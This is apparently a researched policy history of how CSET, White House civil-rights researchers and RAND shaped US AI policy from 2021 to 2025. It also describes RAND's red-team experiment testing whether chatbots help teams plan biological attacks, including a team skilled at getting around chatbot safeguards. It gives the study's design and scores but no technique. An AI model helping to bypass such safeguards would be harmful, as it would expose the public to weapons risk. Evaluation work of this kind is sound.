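Khan and Chhabra also worked on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which supports chip manufacturing in the United States. Buchanan says they deserve a great deal of credit for the law and claims none for himself. In its 2023 annual report, CSET said its early work on supply chains "laid part of the groundwork" for the act. That is plausible, given Khan's career, but CSET was writing for its supporters, and the law had other causes. Buchanan describes the act as a supply chain policy that one could support without believing in very powerful AI.

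The chip controls also help explain why governments moved so quickly in 2023. Buchanan and his colleagues joined a receptive administration with a theory already worked out, but still needed about a year and a half to turn it into a rule. Biden signed his executive order on AI eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. Having specialists on staff was therefore not enough to make the White House act quickly. The comparison is imperfect, because the controls cut off a large market for powerful companies such as Nvidia, and Buchanan thinks it fair that such a decision should take time. But it suggests that much of the speed in 2023 came from the attention of the president and his senior staff.

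The group's earlier work may have helped in other ways. By 2023 Buchanan had taken a contested policy through the agencies and knew where such policies stall. When the White House was looking for things to do on AI that year, he pushed for a contest in which AI systems would find and fix flaws in software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held a similar contest in 2016, before modern AI methods could do much. Buchanan had studied AI and hacking for years, so he knew the earlier contest was worth repeating. DARPA ran the new one, the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2024 and 2025.

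### Was CSET an AI safety organisation?

Open Philanthropy funded CSET largely out of concern about AI accidents and arms races, but the centre's programme was much broader. Its 2023 annual report lists five lines of research. One, called Assessment, covered accidents, unreliable systems, testing and standards. The other four covered the government's use of AI, American competitiveness, the AI workforce, and the methods other countries use to acquire technology. CSET also gave grants for technical research, some of it on making sure that increasingly general AI systems do what their designers intend.

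That list dates from after ChatGPT, so it may exaggerate how much CSET had worked on safety before. CSET did do some earlier work on the subject. In May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT made the possibility obvious, its CyberAI Project published research on how language models could produce disinformation. Security analysts and AI safety researchers would both regard this kind of deliberate misuse as part of their subject.

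The careers of CSET's early staff, like its research, centred on security. Most came from intelligence, defence or cybersecurity, and those who went into the White House spent their first two years largely on China and chips. CSET was a security think tank with some people who worked on AI safety, although safety was its main funder's motive.

The chip controls are even in some tension with that motive. Open Philanthropy had warned against a narrow pursuit of superiority, and the best-documented achievement of CSET's former staff was a policy meant to preserve America's lead. Buchanan calls his own position on it "maximalist". The administration justified the controls by pointing to China's military, including its nuclear weapons programme, though they can also be defended on safety grounds, since a country with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners. When Allen asked whether the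 group had also been thinking about more general AI models in 2022, Buchanan said he had long been convinced of their importance but would not speak for the others.

Not everyone at CSET shared Buchanan's confidence about computing power. In the 2023 report, Murdick named computing power and AI governance as subjects on which policy discussion "can drift toward groupthink", and said that CSET had tried to bring evidence to them. People hired from CSET were therefore trained in a certain kind of analysis but did not necessarily hold a particular view of AI.

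### The documents on Buchanan's hiring

The documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in April 2026 also show that Matheny recruited Buchanan under the IPA and asked him to help with AI policy.

Matheny, a former director of CSET, recruited Buchanan, one of its senior people, soon after leaving the think tank. Critics may see favouritism in this. Matheny had also watched Buchanan work for two years, and few people knew both the technology and national security. A manager with no connection to CSET might well have made the same choice. The documents, as the newspaper describes them, cover how Buchanan was hired and paid, but don't establish whether anyone else was considered.

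The Washington Examiner also linked the hiring to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then worked on the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep controls in place. But Buchanan had published his argument about computing power in the summer of 2020, before Moskovitz invested, which makes a simple story of donor influence unlikely. The newspaper also cautions that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions.

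Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship to serve, and that throughout his career he had worked to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI and that the technology is safe. He said that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used it to hire AI experts. This is a good defence of the law and of his own conduct, but it doesn't answer the objection to donors' influence.

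Those critics can now also point to the two men's later jobs. Chhabra is head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Tarun Chhabra*. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he does some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies. These jobs are poor evidence of what either man wanted in 2021, when Anthropic was new and had little to offer a White House official. But readers can reasonably keep the jobs in mind when either man speaks about export controls today.

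### Where they are now

Matheny has led the RAND Corporation, a much larger research institution, since leaving the White House. Buchanan stayed in government until 2025 and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Khan later advised the House committee on competition with China and then the Secretary of Commerce, for whom he coordinated AI policy. He is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Lohn leads the CyberAI Project that Buchanan once ran.

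Toner became CSET's interim executive director in the second half of 2025. In its March 2026 annual report, CSET lists its priorities as the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, data on scientific progress, and the security and governance of frontier AI. Former officials have also moved from government to CSET. Its advisory board now includes Alan Estevez, who used to run the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls.

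## What did civil-rights and AI ethics researchers in the Biden White House leave behind?

While Buchanan and his colleagues worked on chips, another group of academics in the Biden White House worked on discrimination by software. Employers, landlords, hospitals and police forces already used automated systems to help decide whom to hire, house, treat or investigate, and these researchers wanted safeguards for the people affected. They published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the group's leading members had left by the following spring, so they influenced 2023 policy mainly through their writing and their successors.

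### Where the group came from

The researchers worked at OSTP, whose staff advise the president on science and technology but cannot make regulations. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, led its science and society team. According to the American Institute of Physics, nobody had held such a position at OSTP before. Nelson had written about race and genetics, including a book on African Americans who use DNA tests to trace their ancestry. She ran OSTP for eight months of 2022, after its director, Eric Lander, resigned.

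Two computer scientists on her team, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, had worked together since at least 2015, when they and three colleagues published a method for detecting when an algorithm disadvantages a legally protected group, even unintentionally. Friedler also co-founded FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler*. Venkatasubramanian had spent four years on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Utah. He had also sat on advisory councils for a New York City tool that predicts whether defendants will miss court and for Pennsylvania's First Judicial District, according to Brown University's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*.

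Rashida Richardson, a lawyer, knew legislation and advocacy better than the others. She lobbied and drafted bills for the ACLU in New York, then directed policy research at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI, according to her CV (Richardson 2023). In 2019 she and two co-authors published *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, on how civil rights violations by police distort the data used by crime-prediction software. In May 2021, two months before she joined OSTP, she published advice on how governments should buy data-driven technology. The White House budget office later wrote rules on the same subject.

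| Official | Post at OSTP | Dates | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alondra Nelson | Deputy director for science and society | 2021 to February 2023 | Institute for Advanced Study |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Assistant director for science and justice | May 2021 to August 2022 | Brown University |
| Rashida Richardson | Senior policy adviser for data and democracy | July 2021 to February 2022 | Federal Trade Commission, then Mastercard |
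| Sorelle Friedler | Assistant director for data and democracy | Still in post in December 2022 | Haverford College |

These people belonged to a different expert network from CSET's. Friedler is an affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and Venkatasubramanian joined its board two weeks after the Blueprint came out (Data & Society, 2022). Richardson sat on the advisory board of the privacy group EPIC. Both organisations publicly welcomed the researchers' work. *How to Read the White House’s Blueprint* (Haven, 2022) praised it on Data & Society's behalf the day the Blueprint came out. Such praise shows that OSTP had satisfied the researchers' own circle, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone else thought.

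Foundations had supported this network too. Richardson's CV lists research grants from the Open Society, Ford, MacArthur and Annie E. Casey foundations in 2020 and 2021, and a 2021 fellowship from Schmidt Futures. Venkatasubramanian later complained that Eric Schmidt and Open Philanthropy placed people in government. Richardson's foundation grants were different because they paid for research, but donors with opinions on AI policy had helped to train experts on both sides of the argument.

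### How they wrote the Blueprint

In October 2021 Lander and Nelson announced in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* that OSTP would spend the coming months deciding what rights people should have when software makes decisions about them. They suggested that the government could protect those rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring federal contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws and regulations.

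OSTP began with a public request for information about biometrics, technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. Its staff then held panel discussions, listening sessions and private meetings for a year. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that they heard from hundreds of people, including workers, chief executives and high school students.

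Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that OSTP had also consulted agencies across the federal government, a less public part of the work. Some agencies tried out draft ideas on problems they were already facing. He said colleagues at first asked why his team was being so negative about technology, and he answered that safety belts let people drive faster without making cars worse.

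The finished document ran to 73 pages, most of them practical advice on how to apply five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective. Developers should test them before release, keep monitoring them, and be prepared not to release them at all.
- Algorithms should not discriminate. Designers should look for unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, and publish the results where possible.
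- People should have control over their data, and organisations should collect only what they need for a specific purpose.
- People should know when an automated system is making or influencing a decision about them, and should get an explanation they can understand.
- People should be able to opt out in favour of a human where appropriate, and to reach someone who can put mistakes right.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Its drafters deliberately avoided defining AI. Venkatasubramanian thought the European Union had made a big mistake by trying to define AI in its law, because companies would fight over the wording. He also said, in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022),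 that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

He told Hendrix that what people called AI in October 2022 might change by November, the month ChatGPT was released. The Blueprint applied to language models when they were used to screen tenants or job applicants. It gave officials less help in judging a model's general abilities, such as whether it could help a criminal write malicious code, because its drafters had started from particular uses and the people they affected. That left a gap for specialists in frontier AI to fill in 2023.

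The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) had no legal force. Its opening pages state that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and allow for exceptions in law enforcement and national security. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who broadly admired the Blueprint, told Hendrix that calling it a bill of rights was probably a communications error. He also found its weak treatment of law enforcement disconcerting.

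Venkatasubramanian accepted that the Blueprint was not binding, but said OSTP could not have issued rules. Its staff could not even speak to regulators without a lawyer present. The regulators had uneven powers. Engler gave the example of HireVue, which sells hiring software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against an employer that used HireVue's product to discriminate, but not against HireVue. Venkatasubramanian replied that a Labor Department office could at least issue guidelines to employers with federal contracts. Any binding version of the Blueprint would have had to rely on the separate powers of many agencies, or on Congress.

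### Who was there when ChatGPT arrived

Richardson had left OSTP nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Venkatasubramanian had left three months before. Friedler was still there, and on 5 December she spoke for the office at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Nelson stayed until 10 February 2023. In Axios' *OSTP official Alondra Nelson to step down* (2023), she said the popularity of ChatGPT and similar programs was "probably going to be a real shift in how people engage with technology".

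There is little sign that anyone pushed Nelson or Venkatasubramanian out. Nelson had taken two years' leave from her institute, and Venkatasubramanian returned to Brown after a 15-month appointment. Both left before the extinction statement and the company commitments of 2023, so a new White House interest in catastrophic risk is unlikely to explain their departures. But the timing was unlucky for them, because they had left by the time the president began to ask for ideas on AI. Buchanan, who had also come from a university, was still in the White House.

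Some supporters had worried that the work would lapse with a change of leadership. *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, urged OSTP's incoming director, Arati Prabhakar, to continue the work. The group was collecting signatures in October 2022, and OSTP released the Blueprint before the group had finished.

News broke in March 2023 that Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley law professor who worked on internet policy, was joining OSTP as deputy US chief technology officer for policy. She succeeded Lynne Parker, who had left the previous August. Mulligan's job included advising the office that coordinates federal AI research, and MeriTalk reported that she would help with "advancing the privacy and equity priorities" of the Blueprint. By August she was principal deputy chief technology officer. Biden had still not nominated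 anyone for the top post, according to Axios (2023), so although the best-known civil-rights and AI ethics researchers had left, their successor was the most senior official in that part of OSTP while the White House prepared its order on AI.

### What later policies took from the Blueprint

The first borrowing from the Blueprint came on 16 February 2023, six days after Nelson left, when Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity. The order directed federal agencies to use AI "in a manner that advances equity" and to consult their civil rights offices about it. Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* notes that the order took its definition of algorithmic discrimination directly from the Blueprint. In both documents, such discrimination occurs when automated systems contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex,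 disability or another protected characteristic. *Fast Company*, quoted in CCC Blog's *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article* (2023), called the passage "almost verbatim".

Two drafters would be unlikely to write such a long definition independently. Within five months of its publication, part of the Blueprint, which had no legal force, was in an order that agencies had to follow. This is less surprising given that both texts came from the same White House, and that Biden had made racial equity a priority on his first day in office.

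The Blueprint's effect on regulators is harder to establish. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly declared that existing laws apply to automated systems and promised to enforce them. Richardson had advised the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, until that month and, according to her CV, helped to develop strategy on emerging technology across agencies. She may have worked on the statement, but her CV doesn't list it. Some of these agencies had started work on automated systems before the Blueprint appeared. Venkatasubramanian himself named hiring as an area where officials already understood the problem and had issued guidelines.

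Biden's October 2023 order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, named the Blueprint and the equity order among the steps it would build on, and several of its sections dealt with civil rights. The order's most important consequence for the Blueprint was a set of rules on the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published a draft of the rules within days, according to the law firm Covington. *OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments*, from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, described the draft as part of a series of measures that included the Blueprint and the equity order.

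OMB issued the final rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Federal agencies had to take precautions with any AI that affected people's rights or safety. By December, they had to stop using any system without these precautions unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Agencies had to assess a system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. Where AI affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination, tell people about decisions that went against them, and offer a way to appeal. With a second memorandum that autumn, on buying AI, the government took up Lander and Nelson's suggestion that it use its power as a customer.

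The connection is clearest in OMB's definition of AI that affects rights. The Blueprint had listed civil rights and privacy, equal opportunities, and access to critical services, and OMB used the same three categories in the same order. The Blueprint's second category includes "equitable access to education, housing, credit, employment, and other programs", and OMB repeated the phrase with insurance added. In 2022, Engler had named insurance as a subject that agencies seemed to be neglecting. OMB also included several policing uses in its list of those presumed to affect rights, which partly closed the other gap he had criticised.

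Friedler is a possible link between the documents. According to her biography at Tech Policy Press, she co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to policy on the federal use of AI, although the biography doesn't name OMB's memorandum. Together with the matching text, this makes a good case that the group shaped the content of the rules. The group probably had less influence on whether there were any rules, because a 2020 law already required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI. President Trump had also ordered agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI, and Engler thought most of them had done it badly.

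The rules did not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, and they put no duties on private landlords or employers. But they gave officials something to enforce where the Blueprint had offered only advice.

### Did catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

By autumn 2023, Venkatasubramanian was among the best-known critics of Washington's attention to catastrophic risk. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he called the effective altruists' concern "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering. He asked how likely their predicted disasters were, and how anyone could know. Deborah Raji said their focus was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

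The RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks" alongside other effects of the technology. Venkatasubramanian thought this was unrealistic in Congress. He said people there felt that "we get one shot" before lawmakers lose interest in a subject, and that advocates therefore have to choose.

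Hiday is surely right that one research institution can study both kinds of risk. The dispute is about whether politicians' attention is so limited that one subject displaces the other, and this may differ between branches of government. The White House pursued both. Its October 2023 order required companies to report safety tests on powerful models and led to OMB's rules on discrimination. Senior officials may have spent less time on the civil rights work than they otherwise would have, but it continued and gained legal force.

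Venkatasubramanian's argument is more persuasive for Congress, where a bill needs time on a crowded calendar and a majority in each chamber. But Congress didn't pass a licensing law for frontier AI in 2023 or 2024 either, so it is hard to show that concern about catastrophic risk displaced a civil rights law. Privacy and algorithmic accountability bills were already struggling in 2022, before most senators had heard of existential risk from AI.

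Raji also complained that the people around Open Philanthropy were "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology" that her own side could not match their coordination. Her allies were trying to catch up. In late September 2023 the ACLU, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a Capitol Hill briefing, attended by Senator Cory Booker, on the civil rights effects of existing AI. But an afternoon briefing gives a group less contact with Congress than a fellow who works in an office there every day. If the civil rights researchers lost ground in Congress, having too few people in those offices may have hurt them as much as their rivals' arguments did.

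The two sides agreed more on method than their quarrel suggests. The Blueprint's first principle asks for testing before release, independent evaluation and a willingness not to deploy a system. Specialists in catastrophic risk wanted the same from frontier developers. In 2022 Venkatasubramanian compared the Blueprint's aims to the requirement that drugs be rigorously tested before they reach the market. A year later he shared Raji's objection that licences for advanced AI would favour the leading companies. These views are compatible, because tests can be mandatory without limiting who may build a model. But drug approval is itself a form of licensing, so he would have had to explain how to require the tests without creating a barrier to new companies.

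### What the Trump administration kept

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the equity order and Biden's order on AI. The Blueprint was never official policy, so he had no need to revoke it. It remains on an archived copy of the Biden White House website.

Much of the procedure in OMB's rules outlasted the Biden administration. Trump ordered a revision within days of taking office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced both memorandums. The new version, M-25-21, merged the categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and let people appeal. They also kept their chief AI officers and their public lists of AI uses. OMB removed the language of equity, the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination,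 and the provision for letting people opt out of AI in favour of a human.

Trump went further later that month, when he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Under this legal principle, a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, whatever its designers intended. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had built their 2015 method around it. The principle matters especially for software, since a hiring program has no motives for a court to examine. Job applicants could still sue, because the principle is written into the Civil Rights Act, which a president cannot repeal.

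## How did national security think tanks turn to frontier AI in 2023?

Jason Matheny became president of the RAND Corporation while the civil-rights researchers were finishing their Blueprint. He started on 5 July 2022, as RAND (2022) had announced a month earlier. RAND has done national security research for the American government for about 75 years, and in 2023 it ran three research centres for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. By September 2023, one of its staff was warning senators that AI might let a lone attacker start a pandemic, and RAND was running an experiment on how much chatbots would actually help such an attacker.

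CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, also gave more attention to dangerous models that year, though neither went as far as RAND.

### From military AI to dangerous models

CSET's best-known work of 2021 and 2022 was on chips and Chinese technology. Its 2021 research on disinformation by language models was an early exception. RAND published *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, on the ethics of AI in war, in 2020. It was still the only RAND study in Matheny's footnotes when he testified about AI in March and April 2023.

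On 28 February, Matheny told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two threats deserving more attention (RAND, 2023). He treated them separately, saying that new biological tools might let someone build a virus that killed millions, while AI might produce cyber weapons and disinformation. Eight days later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) connected the two, warning that AI might help to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

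In April, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence* using the Defense Production Act, as Biden later did, to make companies report their largest AI projects. The reports would cover clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In June, Matheny (2023) wrote in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the threshold for training runs should be 10²⁶ operations. If each operation handles a 16-bit number, the April threshold of 10²⁷ bit operations is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little lower than the June one.

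| Date in 2023 | RAND witness and committee | Dangers emphasised | Main proposal for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Matheny, House intelligence | Cyber weapons and disinformation, with engineered viruses as a separate threat | Better intelligence on foreign AI |
| 8 March | Matheny, Senate homeland security | Cyber weapons, disinformation and AI-designed pathogens | Consider regulation and the tracking of AI hardware |
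| 19 April | Matheny, Senate armed services subcommittee | New cyber and biological weapons, theft of models | Compulsory reports on large AI projects |
| 22 June | Matheny, House science | Accidents and misuse | The same reports, plus risk assessments before training and tests before release |
| 19 September | Jeff Alstott, Senate homeland security subcommittee | Pandemics started with AI's help | Independent assessments that could stop a model's release |

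Some of this change reflects the audience, since an intelligence committee wants advice on intelligence and a science committee can do more about testing. But within seven months, RAND's witnesses went from advising the government to watch foreign AI developers to asking it to inspect domestic ones.

They still worried about China. In the April hearing, Matheny said that the most likely danger came from models stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He still wanted export controls and doubted that anyone could verify an international pause on AI, according to Defense Daily. In June he argued that safety would help American companies compete, as it had in aviation and medicine, and that a major accident might damage the AI industry as nuclear accidents had damaged nuclear power. Legislators who cared mostly about staying ahead of China could therefore support safety tests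 without changing their priorities.

Matheny's approach differed from the Blueprint's, which started from particular uses of software. When the committee's chairman asked him about regulating AI by its uses, he replied that perhaps nobody would know a large model's uses in advance, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He suggested that federal contracts with cloud-computing providers require tests of the models trained on their machines.

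### Alstott's licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House. He had been director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and had worked on technology competition and risks at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. By April 2023 he was a senior information scientist at RAND, and he later directed its Center for Technology and Security Policy. Politico called both men prominent in effective altruism.

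On 19 April, the day of Matheny's armed services testimony, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, the policy network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he attached a detailed plan for Congress to license advanced AI and so "constrain the proliferation" of powerful systems. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

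Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. Although it is normal to keep a draft private, this one had already gone to dozens of the people who might write the law, so the plan's likely opponents had less chance to respond than if Alstott had published it.

The figure of 40 comes from Alstott himself and measures how widely he circulated the plan, not how many staff it persuaded. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in the framework they proposed later that year. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to license AI, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the senators got the idea from Alstott, Altman or someone else.

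Matheny made part of the case in public. He recommended licensing to the House science committee, according to Politico, and on 16 August the *Washington Post* published his article "Here's a Simple Way to Regulate Powerful AI Models".

### A warning before the results

Alstott testified in September beside Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS. He said that existing AI could already help non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, according to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). He expected that, without safeguards, the barriers would keep falling until one person could kill millions.

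Senator Maggie Hassan then asked whether terrorists might use AI to develop such weapons. Alstott said there was a risk, but that RAND was still working out how large it was by comparing teams with and without AI. He could not comment on unfinished results. His opening statement was therefore more confident than RAND's experiment could yet justify. He may have meant only that a chatbot would answer some of an attacker's questions, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would make an attack more likely to succeed.

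Alstott proposed six measures:

- Owners of large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them to the government, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations.
- Developers of the most powerful models should protect them from theft during and after training.
- Independent assessors should examine these models before training, at intervals during it and before release. The government could hold back a model that proved unsafe.
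- Companies and government should have a legally protected way to tell one another about safety problems.
- Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, should check their customers.
- Manufacturers should screen longer pieces of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences.

He compared the third measure to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The last two would reduce the danger from biological weapons even if AI turned out to add little to it. The Senate Commerce Committee later claimed in a letter to RAND that Biden's executive order, which RAND helped draft, contained all six measures.

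Murdick was less worried about chatbots. He told the senators that dangerous biological information was already very easy to obtain, and that DNA screening and better control of genomic data probably deserved higher priority. Alstott replied, in effect, that information had been one of the last barriers, because an infectious disease reproduces inside its victims, whereas someone who learns how to design a nuclear weapon still needs the fissile material.

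Senator Mitt Romney said that the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico took this as a sign that Alstott's message had got through. But Romney had already said in his opening remarks that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. He also admitted that he understood about half of the recommendations, and doubted that senators could draft such safeguards themselves. So the testimony seems to have strengthened a fear he already had and shown him how much Congress depended on people like the witnesses.

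### What RAND's experiment found

The experiment Alstott mentioned used red teams, groups of researchers who play attackers. RAND publicised a preliminary report in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), two weeks before Biden signed his order. The final results followed in January 2024.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams of three people. RAND supplied 27 of the 45 participants, and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific supplied the other 18. Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. Each received one of four fictional scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, a second could also use a chatbot, and a third could also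 use a different chatbot. The paper does not name the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1, for a hopeless plan, to 9, for a flawless one. The experts who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and after a discussion everyone scored the plan again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average. The lower result makes sense because an attack whose biology doesn't work will fail even if its logistics are good.

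| Access | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and first chatbot | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and second chatbot | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either chatbot | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a chatbot did slightly worse on average, but if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team's plan reached the range the experts considered satisfactory. Several teams complained that the first chatbot refused to help, and users of the second found they had to spend time checking its answers.

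With only 12 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the results are compatible with anything from chatbots lowering a plan's score by roughly 1.2 points to raising it by roughly 0.8. An increase of 0.8 would matter, since the average plan scored about 3.5. Mouton and colleagues wanted more participants and more models, and noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

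The other three teams differed much more. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, even with a chatbot. A team of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed this score to the team's careful reading of academic papers. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The team members' abilities apparently mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

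RAND said in its announcement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) said this might be an overstatement, because RAND had tested only planning. Walsh similarly criticized an OpenAI experiment, from which the company concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage in finding the necessary information. Critics also objected to OpenAI's use of a statistical correction, without which the advantage would have been statistically significant.

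Later work was more worrying. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, described an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well a newer model, GPT-4o, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which contradicted RAND's earlier conclusion. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They also rejected the reassuring idea that laboratory work depends on practical skill that can't be put into words.

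The two RAND studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The second used newer models, and Brent and McKelvey asked whether a chatbot's guidance was accurate, while Mouton and colleagues asked whether it helped people more than the internet did. A chatbot could give accurate guidance and still add little for someone able to find and understand the papers. Greg McKelvey is an author of both later publications, so they aren't wholly independent. The size of the risk was still under discussion when the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) set out policy options from a meeting of experts the previous June.

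If Brent and McKelvey are right, Alstott's 2023 forecast was more accurate than his description of existing AI. RAND's president and its main witness on AI had warned of the danger before measuring it. That order is defensible when the possible harm is a pandemic and a good experiment takes months. But in September 2023 senators needed to know that they were hearing an expert judgement, and only Hassan's question made that clear.

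### CNAS and CSET

Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, was its best-known advocate of controls on advanced AI. He wrote *Four Battlegrounds*, a book on AI and power, and one of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grants to CNAS was for his work. By October 2023 he had publicly supported licensing, according to Politico.

CNAS also had an AI Safety and Stability project by then. Its researchers' comments on Biden's order, collected by CNAS (2023), suggest that only part of the organisation had turned to frontier AI safety. Of the eight who commented, Scharre and Tim Fist concentrated on safety tests for powerful models. Scharre considered the requirement to report training runs and share test results one of the order's most consequential parts. Fist, who studied how governments could regulate AI through computing power, doubted whether the government could block the release of an unsafe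 model under its existing powers. The other six wrote mainly about subjects such as competition with China, skilled immigration, military AI and the benefits of the technology.

CNAS took up frontier AI while continuing its older work. In February 2024 one of its researchers testified about AI in China's armed forces, according to CNAS (2024).

Murdick, CSET's director, changed his emphasis even less. In June, he told the House science committee that he lay awake worrying about people who trust machines when they shouldn't, or don't trust them when they should. In April, Matheny had also spoken of losing sleep, but over cyber and biological weapons. Murdick wanted better public understanding of AI, a system for reporting harms, and outside audits. He was open to licensing but thought it would require giving existing agencies new powers and perhaps creating a new agency. In September, he suggested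 a different kind of licence, similar to a driving licence, for people who use certain models.

Murdick testified beside Alstott on AI's long-term risks, as Politico reported, but the two were less alike than the report made them sound. Murdick told the senators that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He wanted researchers to watch for signs that this was changing, and hoped that people worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk would find common ground.

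### New evidence, new money or old concerns?

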